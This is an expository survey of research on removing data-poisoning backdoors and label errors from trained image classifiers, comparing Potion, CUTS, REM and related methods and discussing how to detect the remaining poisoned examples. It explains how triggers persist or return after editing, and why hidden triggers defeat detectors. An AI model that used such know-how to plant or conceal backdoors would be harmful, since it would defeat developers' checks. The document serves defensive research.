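In the audit case, suppose the backdoored model answers "aeroplane" for all 50 identified images. The search stops when the weakened model gives that answer for 10 or fewer. About five of the 50 should be real aeroplanes, which leaves a margin of five. Without that margin, the search would keep weakening the model to make it misclassify real aeroplanes.

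The rule assumes that the missed poison responds to the edit as the identified poison does, which is plausible for a random sample with one trigger. It also assumes that serious damage begins only after the backdoor is gone. On CIFAR10, Schoepf and colleagues found that accuracy on the identified poison drops sharply when the trigger stops working, and that ordinary accuracy suffers mainly when the edit goes further. A wide range of values for ρ gave good results, but values below about 10 percent damaged the model, and values of 50 percent or more could stop the search before the backdoor was gone.

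The search adds little computation because the importances do not change between steps. On CIFAR10 with 500 poisoned images, Potion took 11 seconds on average, while retraining took 141.

### How much Potion healed

Schoepf and colleagues repeated the backdoor benchmark on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images and discovery rates from 10 to 100 percent. They added a harder test in which the developer has found only one poisoned image. In the table, "healed" means accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. Changes in retained accuracy are in percentage points.

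| Method | Healed, 10–100% found | Retained accuracy | Healed, one image found | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24 | 0.00 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Retraining | 40.68 | +0.04 | 19.49 | +0.11 |
| Dampening, settings chosen as in the benchmark | 83.41 | −5.68 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Dampening with Potion's search | 87.52 | −3.76 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Squared-length importance with Potion's search | 92.49 | −2.62 | 60.60 | −5.94 |
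| Potion | 93.72 | −1.41 | 68.01 | −1.34 |

The unrepaired model already classifies some triggered images correctly, so the scale starts above zero. Potion closed about 92 percent of the gap between no repair and complete repair, compared with about 80 percent for dampening and about 27 percent for retraining. The retraining figure is an average of results that varied widely across discovery rates.

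Dampening lost an average of 5.68 points across both CIFAR datasets and all three amounts of poison. Goel and colleagues reported a larger loss of 8.94 points, but only for CIFAR10 with 500 poisoned images. Their corresponding figure for CIFAR100 was 3.25, and the mean of the two is 6.1, close to the 5.68 average. In the worst cases, dampening lost up to 20 points.

Both of Potion's changes helped. The new search alone cut dampening's accuracy loss from 5.68 points to 3.76 and healed slightly more poison. With the new search in place, replacing the squared length with the plain length nearly halved the accuracy loss, from 2.62 points to 1.41. This gain came mostly from the small CIFAR10 network. On the larger CIFAR100 network, the two estimates performed about equally well, perhaps because the backdoor is easier to isolate when there are more weights.

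In the single-image test, which the main averages exclude, dampening did nothing, even with Potion's search, while Potion healed 68.01 percent. This is remarkable for one example out of as many as 1,000, but many triggered images still get the wrong answer, and results varied widely between settings. Even with all the poison identified, Potion healed 94.50 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for retraining.

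Schoepf and colleagues also tested other triggers on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, using the same settings. On Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, Potion healed 97.28 percent of the poison when the trigger was a fixed white patch, but only 80.78 percent when it was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. They suggest that a separate patch is easier to remove than a pattern that blends into the picture. When the patch appeared in a random corner, Potion healed 97.67 percent, although the model scored 56.33 percent before any repair. No method could remove this moving patch when given one example of it.

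On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Potion healed 70.83 percent of the poison with the fixed patch. With the wave pattern, dampening healed 75.74 percent and Potion 68.00 percent, but dampening reduced retained accuracy by 6.20 points, compared with 0.71 for Potion. Schoepf and colleagues left out mislabelled examples without a trigger, because these share no pattern for the method to remove.

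### Subtracting the corruption

Dampening and Potion shrink individually selected weights. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the whole change that the bad data made to the weights and subtract it. Their method, CUTS, is for developers who no longer have the original training data. It needs a proxy set, a small collection of examples with the same kind of corruption. If the developer knows that the trigger is a white corner, they can make a proxy set by adding the corner to any suitable photographs and labelling each one "aeroplane".

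The method first makes the problem worse. It fine-tunes the backdoored model, with weights θ, on the proxy set until the model gives the planted label almost every time. Call the new weights θ_proxy. The difference

v = θ_proxy − θ

is an estimate of the direction in which the corruption moved the weights. The repair goes the opposite way:

θ_repaired = θ − s × v

CUTS chooses the scale s by trying values from 0.05 to 4.0 and taking the smallest that brings the attack success rate on the proxy set down to 1 percent.

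This method applies task arithmetic, which treats the weight change from fine-tuning as a skill that one can add to or subtract from a model. Mozafari and colleagues assume that training on partly corrupted data moves the weights by roughly the sum of a clean change and a corrupt one. If the two barely interfere, subtracting the corrupt change leaves the clean one intact.

If the fine-tuning consisted of one gradient step, subtracting it would be the same as gradient ascent on the proxy set. In practice it takes many steps, which approach a stopping point because the loss cannot fall below zero. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, so it needs strict limits to avoid ruining the model.

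A month earlier, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) had applied the same subtraction to CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. With 2,000 triggered images that the model had not trained on, the subtraction reduced the attack success rate from more than 91 percent to less than 2 percent on three datasets with three kinds of trigger. The models kept about 96 percent of their accuracy on clean images. A weight change computed from a backdoored ImageNet model also worked against the same trigger in models trained on other datasets, so it seems to capture the trigger rather than particular images.

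Neither paper tests what happens as the discovery rate falls. Mozafari and colleagues set aside 2 percent of the training images before any corruption (1,000 images for CIFAR10) and added the known trigger to all of them. The developer in this experiment knows exactly what the corruption looks like but has identified none of the actual target data, so α is zero. The missed data cannot interfere because CUTS never uses the training set. In the audit, staff who noticed the white corner could build a proxy set of any size. If the trigger were imperceptible, they would have only the 50 images from the audit, and the experiments do not show whether that is enough.

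Mozafari and colleagues compared CUTS with Potion on models trained on data that was 2 to 20 percent poisoned, mostly far more than in the earlier benchmark. They scored each repair by multiplying accuracy on clean images by the share of triggered images on which the attack failed. On CLIP, CUTS averaged 90.3 and Potion 54.5, while a model trained without the poison would score 94.5. The ranking depended on the network, however. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, in percent. Both methods brought the attack success rate below 2 percent in every case.

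| Network | Data poisoned | Before repair | Potion | CUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 2% | 90.3 | 85.9 | 69.2 |
| | 10% | 89.9 | 84.8 | 62.2 |
| | 20% | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.1 |
| DINOv3, pretrained | 2% | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| | 10% | 98.7 | 27.1 | 98.4 |
| | 20% | 98.5 | 10.1 | 98.0 |

CUTS preserved almost all the accuracy of DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, while Potion reduced it to chance level at the highest poisoning rate. On the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, which is closer to the networks in the 2024 benchmark, Potion preserved more accuracy than CUTS every time. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which seems to separate the directions for different tasks. When they moved the ResNet-18's weights the same distance in a random direction, its accuracy fell to between 53 and 72 percent, while the same test hardly affected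 DINOv3.

Potion may also have been at a disadvantage. It normally uses each weight's importance for the full training set, which a developer without that data would have only if someone had saved it. Mozafari and colleagues also ran Potion until the attack success rate fell below 1 percent, a much stricter stopping point than the 20 percent rule, so it may have kept editing weights after the backdoor was largely gone. Heavy poisoning also makes Potion's task harder, because a trigger in a fifth of the data raises the importance of the backdoor's weights for the data as a whole.

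The experiments also suggest why clean data alone rarely removes a backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues had proposed that poison moves the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the updates from clean examples, but had tested this only on a linear model. Mozafari and colleagues found that in deep networks, too, v was nearly perpendicular to the change from fine-tuning on clean images. That fine-tuning left the attack success rate at or near 100 percent. A few examples with the trigger therefore help the developer more than the same number of clean ones.

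CUTS can also repair some of the damage from random wrong labels, which involve no trigger. The proxy set then consists of images with random labels. Because there is no attack success rate, CUTS uses the scale at which images with similar representations in the network most often receive the same predicted label. With 40 percent of CIFAR10 labels wrong, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.2 to 95.5 percent, close to the 98.5 percent of a model trained only on the correctly labelled images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch improved only from 60.0 to 65.8 percent, compared with 87.4 percent when trained only on the correctly labelled images.

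## How the pattern in the bad data decides which method works

Dampening could remove a trigger given a few poisoned images, but it did not repair swapped labels at any discovery rate. So whether a method works depends on both what the bad examples have in common and how many of them the developer has found.

In 2025 Schoepf and colleagues named this property regularity. They plotted unlearning tasks with regularity on one axis and the discovery rate on the other. Every earlier method they tested worked in one region of the plot and failed badly elsewhere. They designed REM (Redirection for Erasing Memory) to work across the whole plot.

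### Measuring regularity

Informally, a corruption has high regularity if the corrupted examples resemble one another and similar examples share the same wrong label. To measure this, Schoepf and colleagues recommend the consistency score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised for ordinary datasets in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. Jiang and colleagues explain the idea with English past tenses. A learner can work out "kissed" from other verbs but has to memorise "went". "Sang" and "rang" fall in between because a few irregular verbs share their pattern.

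The score of a training example (x, y) is the chance that a model gets it right after training only on other examples:

consistency(x, y) = average over n of Pr[f(x; S_n) = y]

Here S_n is a random set of n training examples that excludes x, and f(x; S_n) is the prediction for x from a model trained on that set. An ordinary chair scores high because even a small set contains similar chairs, while a throne made of swords scores low because few objects like it appear even in a large set.

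Computing this score exactly for all of CIFAR10 would require training more than 2 trillion models. Jiang and colleagues estimated it by training 2,000 models at each of nine set sizes and testing every model on all the images outside its training set. They also found a substitute that takes much less computation: how early in training a network learns an example. Its rank correlation with the score reached about 0.9. Examples that agree with one another push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them sooner.

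To measure the regularity of a corruption, Schoepf and colleagues draw S_n only from the target data C. The score then shows how well the bad examples predict one another's labels. They tested three kinds of corruption, each with 1,000 images, and the definition implies roughly what each should score:

- With random mislabelling, each image gets a wrong label picked at random. The other bad images give no clue to it, so the score stays near chance, about one in ten.
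- With two swapped classes, such as cats and dogs, other cats labelled "dog" do help to predict the label. The score is well above chance, but it can't exceed the accuracy with which a model tells cats from dogs.
- With a shared trigger, every image has the label "aeroplane". Even a few other poisoned images are enough to predict it, so the score is close to 1.

Schoepf and colleagues ranked the three corruptions in this order by argument, and noted that the published CIFAR10 scores agree with the ranking.

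The adapted score can rate random labelling errors as highly as a backdoor. Suppose a contractor labels 500 random photographs "aeroplane", with no trigger in them. A model trained only on those photographs would always answer "aeroplane", so they would score high. But a network trained on the full set would have to memorise each error, because nothing in the images separates the mislabelled photographs from the 49,500 correctly labelled ones. Drawing S_n from the full training set avoids this problem, since the correct photographs would then lead the model to the true class.

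### What one missed example can do

Regularity also determines how much damage the missed data does. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two effects of a training example. Its self-influence is the change that including it makes to the model's answer on that same example:

self-influence(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, trained with i] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, trained without i]

Its cross-influence is the same difference measured on some other example. Researchers call an example with high self-influence memorised.

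If a contractor randomly mislabels a truck as "frog", the network gives that answer for the truck only if it trained on that file, so the file has high self-influence. Its cross-influence is low because the error hardly affects other images. Retraining without the file corrects the answer. A truck with the attacker's white corner has almost no self-influence or cross-influence, because hundreds of other poisoned images teach the same association. Triantafillou and colleagues note that removing examples with low influence of both kinds leaves a model unchanged. Retraining without 50 of 500 poisoned images therefore leaves the backdoor in place, because the other 450 still teach it.

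The two axes of the map therefore interact. With random errors, retraining corrects the ones the developer found and relearns the rest. If the network memorises every missed error and is right on a share a of ordinary images, then

healed ≈ α × a

so finding half the errors heals about 45 percent of them when a is 90 percent. With a trigger, healing stays near a tenth, the share of poisoned images that really are aeroplanes, until too few missed images remain to install the backdoor. It then rises steeply towards a. Schoepf and colleagues found this pattern when they retrained: the higher the regularity, the larger and more sudden the loss from missed data.

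A few hundred random labelling errors may do little harm to other images, but several thousand can lower accuracy on all of them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave a tenth of the CIFAR10 training images random wrong labels. These images contributed about as much to the size of the gradients as all the correctly labelled ones together, and pushed the weights in nearly the opposite direction.

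Clean data also affects the two corruptions differently. Mozafari and colleagues trained CLIP with 60 percent random labels, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR10 images, which raised its accuracy from 51.9 to 94.2 percent. The same treatment did not remove their backdoor, because clean photographs never show the trigger with a correct label.

### Example-tied dropout

If a network memorises random errors one by one, a developer might be able to confine them to certain neurons and later switch those neurons off. Maini and colleagues first looked for where a trained network stores these errors. For a given image, they switched off the most important neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer. In convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, they switched off whole channels. It took an average of 5.1 neurons to change the answer for a mislabelled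 image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered across many layers, so removing a single layer would not have erased the errors.

They then designed a training method, example-tied dropout, that sets the location in advance. Dropout means switching off some neurons during training. In this version, part of every layer stays on for all images. Each training image also has its own fixed, random selection of the remaining neurons, which are active only when that image is in the batch. After training, the developer switches off all the image-specific neurons.

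The always-active neurons receive updates from every truck in the dataset, so the many correct labels counteract the one truck labelled "frog". The neurons specific to that image receive far fewer opposing updates, so the network can store the error there. With a tenth of the CIFAR10 labels wrong, the complete network reproduced 99.3 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 3.1 percent without the image-specific neurons. With ordinary dropout and a similar share of active neurons, the network still fit 99.5 percent of the wrong labels.

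Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9 to 90.8 percent, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 percent. Most of the training images that the network began to misclassify were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. Example-tied dropout treats a rare but correct example much like an error, because the network has to memorise both.

Example-tied dropout needs no identified set, so it works even when α is zero, but it does not work against a trigger. The poisoned images all update the always-active neurons in the same direction, so the network learns that a white corner means "aeroplane" much as it learns that wings do. Schoepf and colleagues found that neither example-tied dropout nor a smaller network made any real difference to the backdoor.

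A developer must also choose example-tied dropout before the original training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used a similar design in language models with about a billion parameters, giving each repeated text its own neurons. They found that in normally trained models, memorised natural text becomes entangled with general language ability and is hard to remove afterwards.

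### Where each method fails

The table summarises the map that Schoepf and colleagues drew from their experiments.

| Method | Random wrong labels | Two swapped classes | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Corrects mainly the errors found | Improves as more are found | Fails until most are found |
| Potion | Ruins the model | Ruins the model | Works with few examples |
| Gradient ascent | Weak | Weak | Better |
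| Example-tied dropout | Works with no examples | Helps with no examples | No real effect |
| REM | Works | Works | Works |

Potion looks for a small group of weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the rest of the data. A trigger probably has one such group, while a thousand random errors probably have a thousand small groups that together cover much of the network. Potion weakens more and more weights until the model stops giving the planted labels on F. With random errors, it damages the whole model before reaching that point. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent has the same difficulty, because it too must change weights spread across the network.

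Example-tied dropout has the opposite strengths. It helps with swapped classes because most cats still have the right label. If the 1,000 swaps divide evenly between the two classes, 500 of the 5,000 cats are labelled "dog", and the network has to learn these as exceptions. This corruption is milder than in the 2024 benchmark, where half of the cats had the wrong label.

A developer who can see a white corner in all 50 identified images knows which column of the table applies and can choose Potion. The map is more useful when the pattern is invisible or the training data contains several kinds of corruption.

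### REM in four steps

Methods that train on the retain set preserve accuracy but relearn the corruption that was missed. Methods that use only the identified set avoid relearning it, but they damage the model and do not repair it afterwards. REM trains on the contaminated data but is designed to store the corruption in a part of the network that the developer later discards.

It first adds new channels with random starting weights to each convolutional layer. At this point, everything the network has learned is in the original channels.

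The next step removes the corruption from the original part, using only F. REM does this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method developed for language models. Like gradient ascent, NPO raises the model's loss on the examples to forget, but it pushes less hard as the loss grows. Let r be the current loss divided by the loss before REM began. With the setting that Schoepf and colleagues use, NPO increases

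log(1 + r)

whose slope is 1/(1 + r). The slope is a half at the start, when r is 1, and a tenth once the loss has grown ninefold. The step ends when the original part gives the planted label on fewer than 20 percent of F. Schoepf and colleagues chose NPO over Potion because Potion can damage a model beyond repair when the errors share no trigger.

The third step repairs the original part and steers the corruption into the added one. It trains on all the data, including F and the missed examples, with their wrong labels unchanged. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

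2 × average over D of log(1 + r_both) − 2 × average over F of log(1 + r_original)

where r_both comes from the expanded network and r_original from the original part alone. The first term rewards the expanded network for fitting every label, which restores ordinary accuracy. The second term penalises the original part for fitting the planted labels on F by itself. The network can satisfy both terms only if the added part supplies those labels.

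Every training image passes through the whole original part, but a mask limits it to a fifth of the added neurons, as in example-tied dropout. Each image outside F has its own random mask, while all the identified examples in F share one, so the added neurons they use learn whatever those examples have in common. If each example in F had a separate mask, the added part could memorise them individually without learning the trigger.

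REM cannot assign the missed images to the channel because nobody knows which they are, yet these are the images it most needs to redirect. But two random selections of a fifth of the neurons share about a fifth of their neurons on average. A missed image with the white corner therefore passes through some of the channel, which already pushes the answer towards "aeroplane", so training pushes the original part less strongly to relearn the association. The channel doesn't help in this way with a missed random error, but the network can memorise that error in the image's own selection.

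If many images shared a mask during original training, the channel might also absorb useful knowledge about trucks and frogs. Schoepf and colleagues argue that this is unlikely after training, since the original part already holds that knowledge and reusing it is easier than learning it again. They remove the corruption first because, if the original part still held it, training would not need to store it in the added part.

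In the last step the developer discards the added part, which leaves a network of the original size.

To check that redirection happens, Schoepf and colleagues tracked a backdoored ResNet-9, a small image network, over five rounds of REM with half the poison identified. The original part's accuracy on the planted labels fell from 99.0 percent to about 10 percent, while the expanded network kept producing those labels. They describe 10 percent as chance level for ten classes. But a perfectly repaired model would also score 10 percent if a tenth of the poisoned images really were aeroplanes, the planted label, so this figure alone does not show that the original part recovered the correct labels.

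### Results across the map

For the main comparison, Schoepf and colleagues averaged each method's results over the three corruptions and ten discovery rates, from 10 to 100 percent. "Healed" is accuracy on the corrupted training images, measured against their true labels. They used training images because random errors barely affect results on new ones. The combined score is the product of healed and retained accuracy in each run, averaged across runs, so a method must do well on both to score highly. The first three columns of figures come from a ResNet-9 at half its usual capacity on CIFAR10. The last comes from a vision transformer on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All figures are percentages.

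| Method | Healed | Retained accuracy | Combined | Combined, full-size ResNet-9 | Combined, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 | 59.65 | 73.27 |
| Example-tied dropout, then REM | 83.26 | 88.05 | 73.19 | – | 72.80 |
| NPO | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 | 47.20 | 65.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 | 44.20 | 67.14 |
| Example-tied dropout | 56.97 | 88.00 | 50.11 | – | 51.41 |
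| Retraining | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 | 40.41 | 56.36 |
| SCRUB | 47.09 | 90.71 | 42.69 | 24.63 | 55.29 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 | 37.13 | Out of memory |
| No repair | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 | 13.78 | 51.02 |

REM healed far more than retraining and kept the same ordinary accuracy. It took about 11 percent of the original training time. It used the same settings for every task, so a developer may not need to tune it.

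Potion does well on both healing and retained accuracy in some runs and badly on both in others. As a result, multiplying its average healing by its average retained accuracy gives about 26, well below its combined score of 36.16. Example-tied dropout used no identified examples and healed slightly more than retraining, but it lost about 2.5 points of retained accuracy. Gradient ascent, which the 2024 benchmark had left out, did better than most of the methods in it.

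In one set of runs, REM healed missed errors even though the errors shared no pattern. With half of the random errors identified, it healed about 77 percent of all the random errors. Even if it healed every identified error, it must also have healed more than half of the missed ones. This result is partly due to the half-size network, which has less capacity to memorise errors.

That advantage affects the whole comparison. Before any repair, the half-size network correctly classified 35.33 percent of the corrupted images, against 15.24 percent for the full-size one. On the full-size network, REM healed 65.35 percent, still the highest of any method but well below 81.16. The transformer also resisted random errors without any repair, so REM's lead there was smaller, with gradient ascent six points behind.

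REM's lead shrinks when fewer images are corrupted, because the network has fewer missed images from which to relearn the trigger. On Imagenette, with only 100 corrupted images, REM's combined score was 60.98, SCRUB's 54.52 and retraining's 51.49. Potion's collapse also depends on the setting. In another set of CIFAR10 runs, with masks a quarter of the size, Potion scored 67.68 and REM 76.38. Potion uses no masks, so the difference probably comes from the networks it was repairing, which seem to have been trained with example-tied dropout.

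### What produces the gain

Schoepf and colleagues also removed parts of REM's repair step to see what each contributed.

| Version of REM | Healed | Retained accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
| Without continued removal from the original part | 78.94 | 90.55 | 71.38 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set instead of redirection | 77.31 | 90.39 | 69.82 |
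| Removal only (NPO) | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 |

These averages support a weaker claim than theirs that redirection is essential. Most of the improvement over NPO remains without redirection, when the developer fine-tunes on the contaminated retain set and keeps pushing the original part away from the planted labels on F. Redirection adds 3.6 points. It may matter more for a trigger at low discovery rates, where ordinary fine-tuning is most dangerous, and an average over thirty combinations would dilute that effect.

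Training with example-tied dropout before applying REM improved healing for less regular corruptions at low discovery rates, but lowered retained accuracy by about 2.5 points. That could be a reasonable trade for a developer who expects mostly random errors.

REM's binary masks are a known weakness. Each neuron is either on or off for a given image, so a missed image reaches the identified channel only through chance overlap. REM did better when it was given all the corrupted images before assigning masks. Softer masks might let missed examples drift towards the channel during training, but Schoepf and colleagues left that for later work. REM also needs the full training set, which many developers no longer have, and inherits any faults of the method it uses for removal. All the experiments used small image classifiers. Schoepf and colleagues expect REM to work at larger scale because *Memorization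 Sinks* did, but that work prevented memorisation during training rather than removing it from a finished model.

### Tests in 2026

Real errors rarely fit one of the three corruptions exactly. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) tests whether the choice of method should depend on the kind of error by comparing five unlearning strategies on four artificial kinds of label error and one real noisy dataset. Two of the artificial kinds are not in the REM experiments: errors that are more likely on some images than others, and images that belong to none of the classes. The comparison assumes that someone has already identified the noisy examples, so it varies how regular the errors are but does not test what happens when some bad data is missed.

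Mozafari and colleagues had already tried their subtraction method on Clothing1M, a real collection of clothing photographs with unreliable labels. They did not know the pattern of the errors, so they built their proxy set with random ones. Subtraction raised accuracy from 66.42 to 69.26 percent, while fine-tuning on 1,000 trusted labels raised it to 71.64 percent. Assuming random errors may have made the subtraction less effective, but they did not test a proxy set with more regular errors.

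According to Triantafillou and colleagues, who include three of REM's developers, nobody yet knows how large F must be for a given regularity and method, or when a developer should spend money finding more bad examples instead of relying on the method to generalise from a few.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, give a mathematical reason why a method needs some regularity in the bad data to generalise. They edit a single layer by deleting the directions in which its activity on F differs most from its activity on the other data. They prove that if F is a random sample of the ordinary data, these directions are noise and the edit removes nothing real. A trigger supplies a common direction. With 10 percent of the poisoned CIFAR10 images identified, the edit cut the attack success rate on a ResNet-18 to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent, while retraining left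 it between 76 and 100 percent.

However, the backdoor returned after one to ten further training steps. In one version of the test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored it, while the same step had little effect on a model that had never contained the backdoor. The edit had blocked the trigger at one layer, but earlier layers still detected it. REM changes every layer of the original part, so it may remove more, but Schoepf and colleagues evaluated only the model's outputs, which can't show whether the trigger was deleted or just disconnected.

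## Inferring which other training examples are bad

A developer who has found 100 poisoned images could use them to search for the rest, delete all the suspect images and retrain. If the search found nearly all the poison, retraining would work again. Goel and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024 but warned that the search may be impossible in realistic cases.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

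Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of search since the early 2000s as positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. In corrective unlearning, the positives are the target data C. The developer has labels for F, and any other training example could be good or bad.

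One simple approach is to train a classifier to tell F from all the remaining data, as if the remaining data were clean. This works better than it sounds. If F is a random sample of C, then for an example with content x,

Pr[identified | x] = α × Pr[bad | x]

The classifier estimates the left-hand side, so all its scores are too low by the same factor, but they still rank the examples correctly. Missed images with the white corner should rank near the top. Dividing each score by α gives the probability that the example is bad.

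The developer usually doesn't know α, however. Let π be the bad share of the whole training set. Then

α = |F| / (π|D|)

Suppose a tip-off exposes 50 poisoned images in a set of 50,000. These could be all the poisoned images (π = 0.1 percent) or a tenth of them (π = 1 percent), and Bekker and Davis explain that it's impossible to tell which from the data without further assumptions. Auditing a random sample gives at least a rough estimate of π. It also identifies clean images, so the search becomes ordinary classification with labelled examples of both classes.

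Tip-offs and automatic filters also tend to produce a biased F. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which the positives that most resemble negatives are the least likely to be labelled, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. A classifier trained on the dangerous documents that a filter caught will learn to recognise obvious ones, but the documents the filter missed are mostly subtle.

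### Why the search can fail

Goel and colleagues argue that the difficulty of inferring the other bad examples depends on how many the developer has already identified, how many dimensions the data has and how subtle the manipulation is. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), while their largest identified set of poisoned images contained 500. Attackers also try to make triggers imperceptible.

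A theorem by Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, makes the argument more precise. Suppose the learner must choose from a fixed family of rules, one of which separates good from bad perfectly. To get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of labelled positives that grows in proportion to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. Unlabelled data cannot make up for a shortage of positives, however much of it there is. For rules that compare a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers with a threshold, d is 3,073, far more than the 50 or 100 images an audit might find.

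This is a worst-case result, meaning that every learning method fails on some dataset. The white corner is a much easier case. The trigger whitens about three of the 1,024 pixels, so a developer could consider only rules of the form "these three pixels are all white". There are about 178 million such rules. The VC dimension of a finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so here it is at most 27, and a hundred examples could well be enough. The number of dimensions matters less than whether the developer can guess what kind of pattern to look for, which an attacker tries to prevent by hiding the trigger.

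With a biased F, the learner needs more examples. If some kind of bad data turns up in F at only a tenth of its true rate, the number needed rises about tenfold. The guarantees become very weak when no rule in the family is perfect and the developer doesn't know π. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a learner can then promise only an error rate of about

max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

times that of the best rule, and that no learner can promise better. With 1 percent poison the factor is 99. If the best rule makes mistakes on 0.1 percent of the images, the guarantee is an error rate of 9.9 percent, whereas flagging nothing at all would be wrong on only 1 percent.

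The developer can also choose which examples to inspect next instead of relying on the first F. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyses a procedure that keeps every rule consistent with the bad examples found so far and inspects examples only where those rules disagree. The number of inspections then grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, which is far fewer when the error rate must be very low. If the inspector recognises only a share ω of the bad examples, the number of inspections rises in proportion to 1/ω. A trigger that the inspector spots one time in ten therefore takes ten times as many inspections, and a trigger that the inspector can't see is never found. The analysis again assumes that one of the rules is exactly right.

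### What a good detector leaves behind

Suppose the developer has identified 100 of 500 poisoned images and trains a detector that catches 90 percent of the remaining 400 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean images.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 495 | 855 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 49,005 | 49,045 |

Only 42 percent of the flagged images are poisoned, because clean images outnumber the missed poisoned images by more than 120 to one. For 90 percent of the flagged images to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.08 percent of the clean images.

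If the developer deletes all the flagged images as well as the original 100, the discovery rate rises from 20 to 92 percent. The 40 poisoned images left behind may or may not be enough to sustain the backdoor; Goel and colleagues planted a working one with 100. The deletion also removes 1 percent of the clean images, which should hardly affect overall accuracy. The loss could matter more if the wrongly flagged images have something in common. For example, a detector that has learned to flag white corners may also flag many clean photographs with white backgrounds, and the retrained model could then do worse on those.

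False alarms do much more damage to methods that edit the model than to retraining, which benefits from a long list even if much of it is wrong. Suppose the developer gives Potion the 100 identified images and the 855 flagged ones as F, and that the model initially matches all 955 labels. Under its 20 percent rule, Potion stops when the model matches only 191 of them. Even if Potion removed the backdoor completely, it would have to make the model misclassify at least 304 of the 495 clean images in F before stopping. Potion needs a short, accurate list, so the developer would do better to give it only the 100 identified images.

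A person could also check the 855 flagged images and remove the false alarms. Finding 360 more poisoned images by random inspection would require checking about 45,000 images.

Choosing a detector is difficult because the developer can't fill in the table above. If F is a random sample, the developer can hold some of it back to estimate recall, the share of poison caught, but without known clean images can't estimate precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned. Bekker and Davis describe a score that avoids this problem:

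recall² / share of all images flagged

The score is proportional to precision times recall, so it ranks detectors in the same order. The detector above flags 945 of the 50,000 images, including 90 of the 100 already identified as poisoned, and scores 43. A stricter one that caught 80 percent of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the clean images would score 64. But it would leave 80 poisoned images instead of 40, so a developer who plans to retrain should give recall more weight than this score does.

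### Tracing one wrong answer to its causes

Developers often discover poisoning when a deployed model makes a strange mistake, before they have found any bad training examples. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such mistake and traces it back to the training images responsible.

Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction without retraining the model. With the sign chosen so that examples supporting the prediction score high, the influence of training example i on a test example t is

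influence(i, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Two examples with similar gradients push the weights in similar directions, so training on one makes the model more confident about the other. H is far too large to compute for a neural network, so Li and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC.

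Influence scores alone work poorly because many clean images also contribute to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues therefore measure how the scores change when they give the affected test image a random new label and alter it with an ordinary transformation, such as a blur or a rotation. The influence of the poisoned images drops sharply, since the changes break their link to the test image, while the influence of most clean images doesn't change consistently. The method repeats this with several transformations and flags a training image if its score drops by more than a set amount in nearly all of them.

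They tested three attacks on a ResNet18. One used a visible patch, and another used a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, hides patterns in correctly labelled images to make the model misclassify a particular test image. The number of clean images flagged in the table is an estimate based on the other two rates.

| Attack | Dataset | Poison found | Flagged images that were poisoned | Clean images flagged |
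|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR10 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 |
| Faint pattern | CIFAR10 | 100% | 13.3% | 3,300 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR10 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,800 |
| Patch | CIFAR100 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 600 |
| Faint pattern | CIFAR100 | 100% | 2.9% | 4,200 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR100 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,600 |

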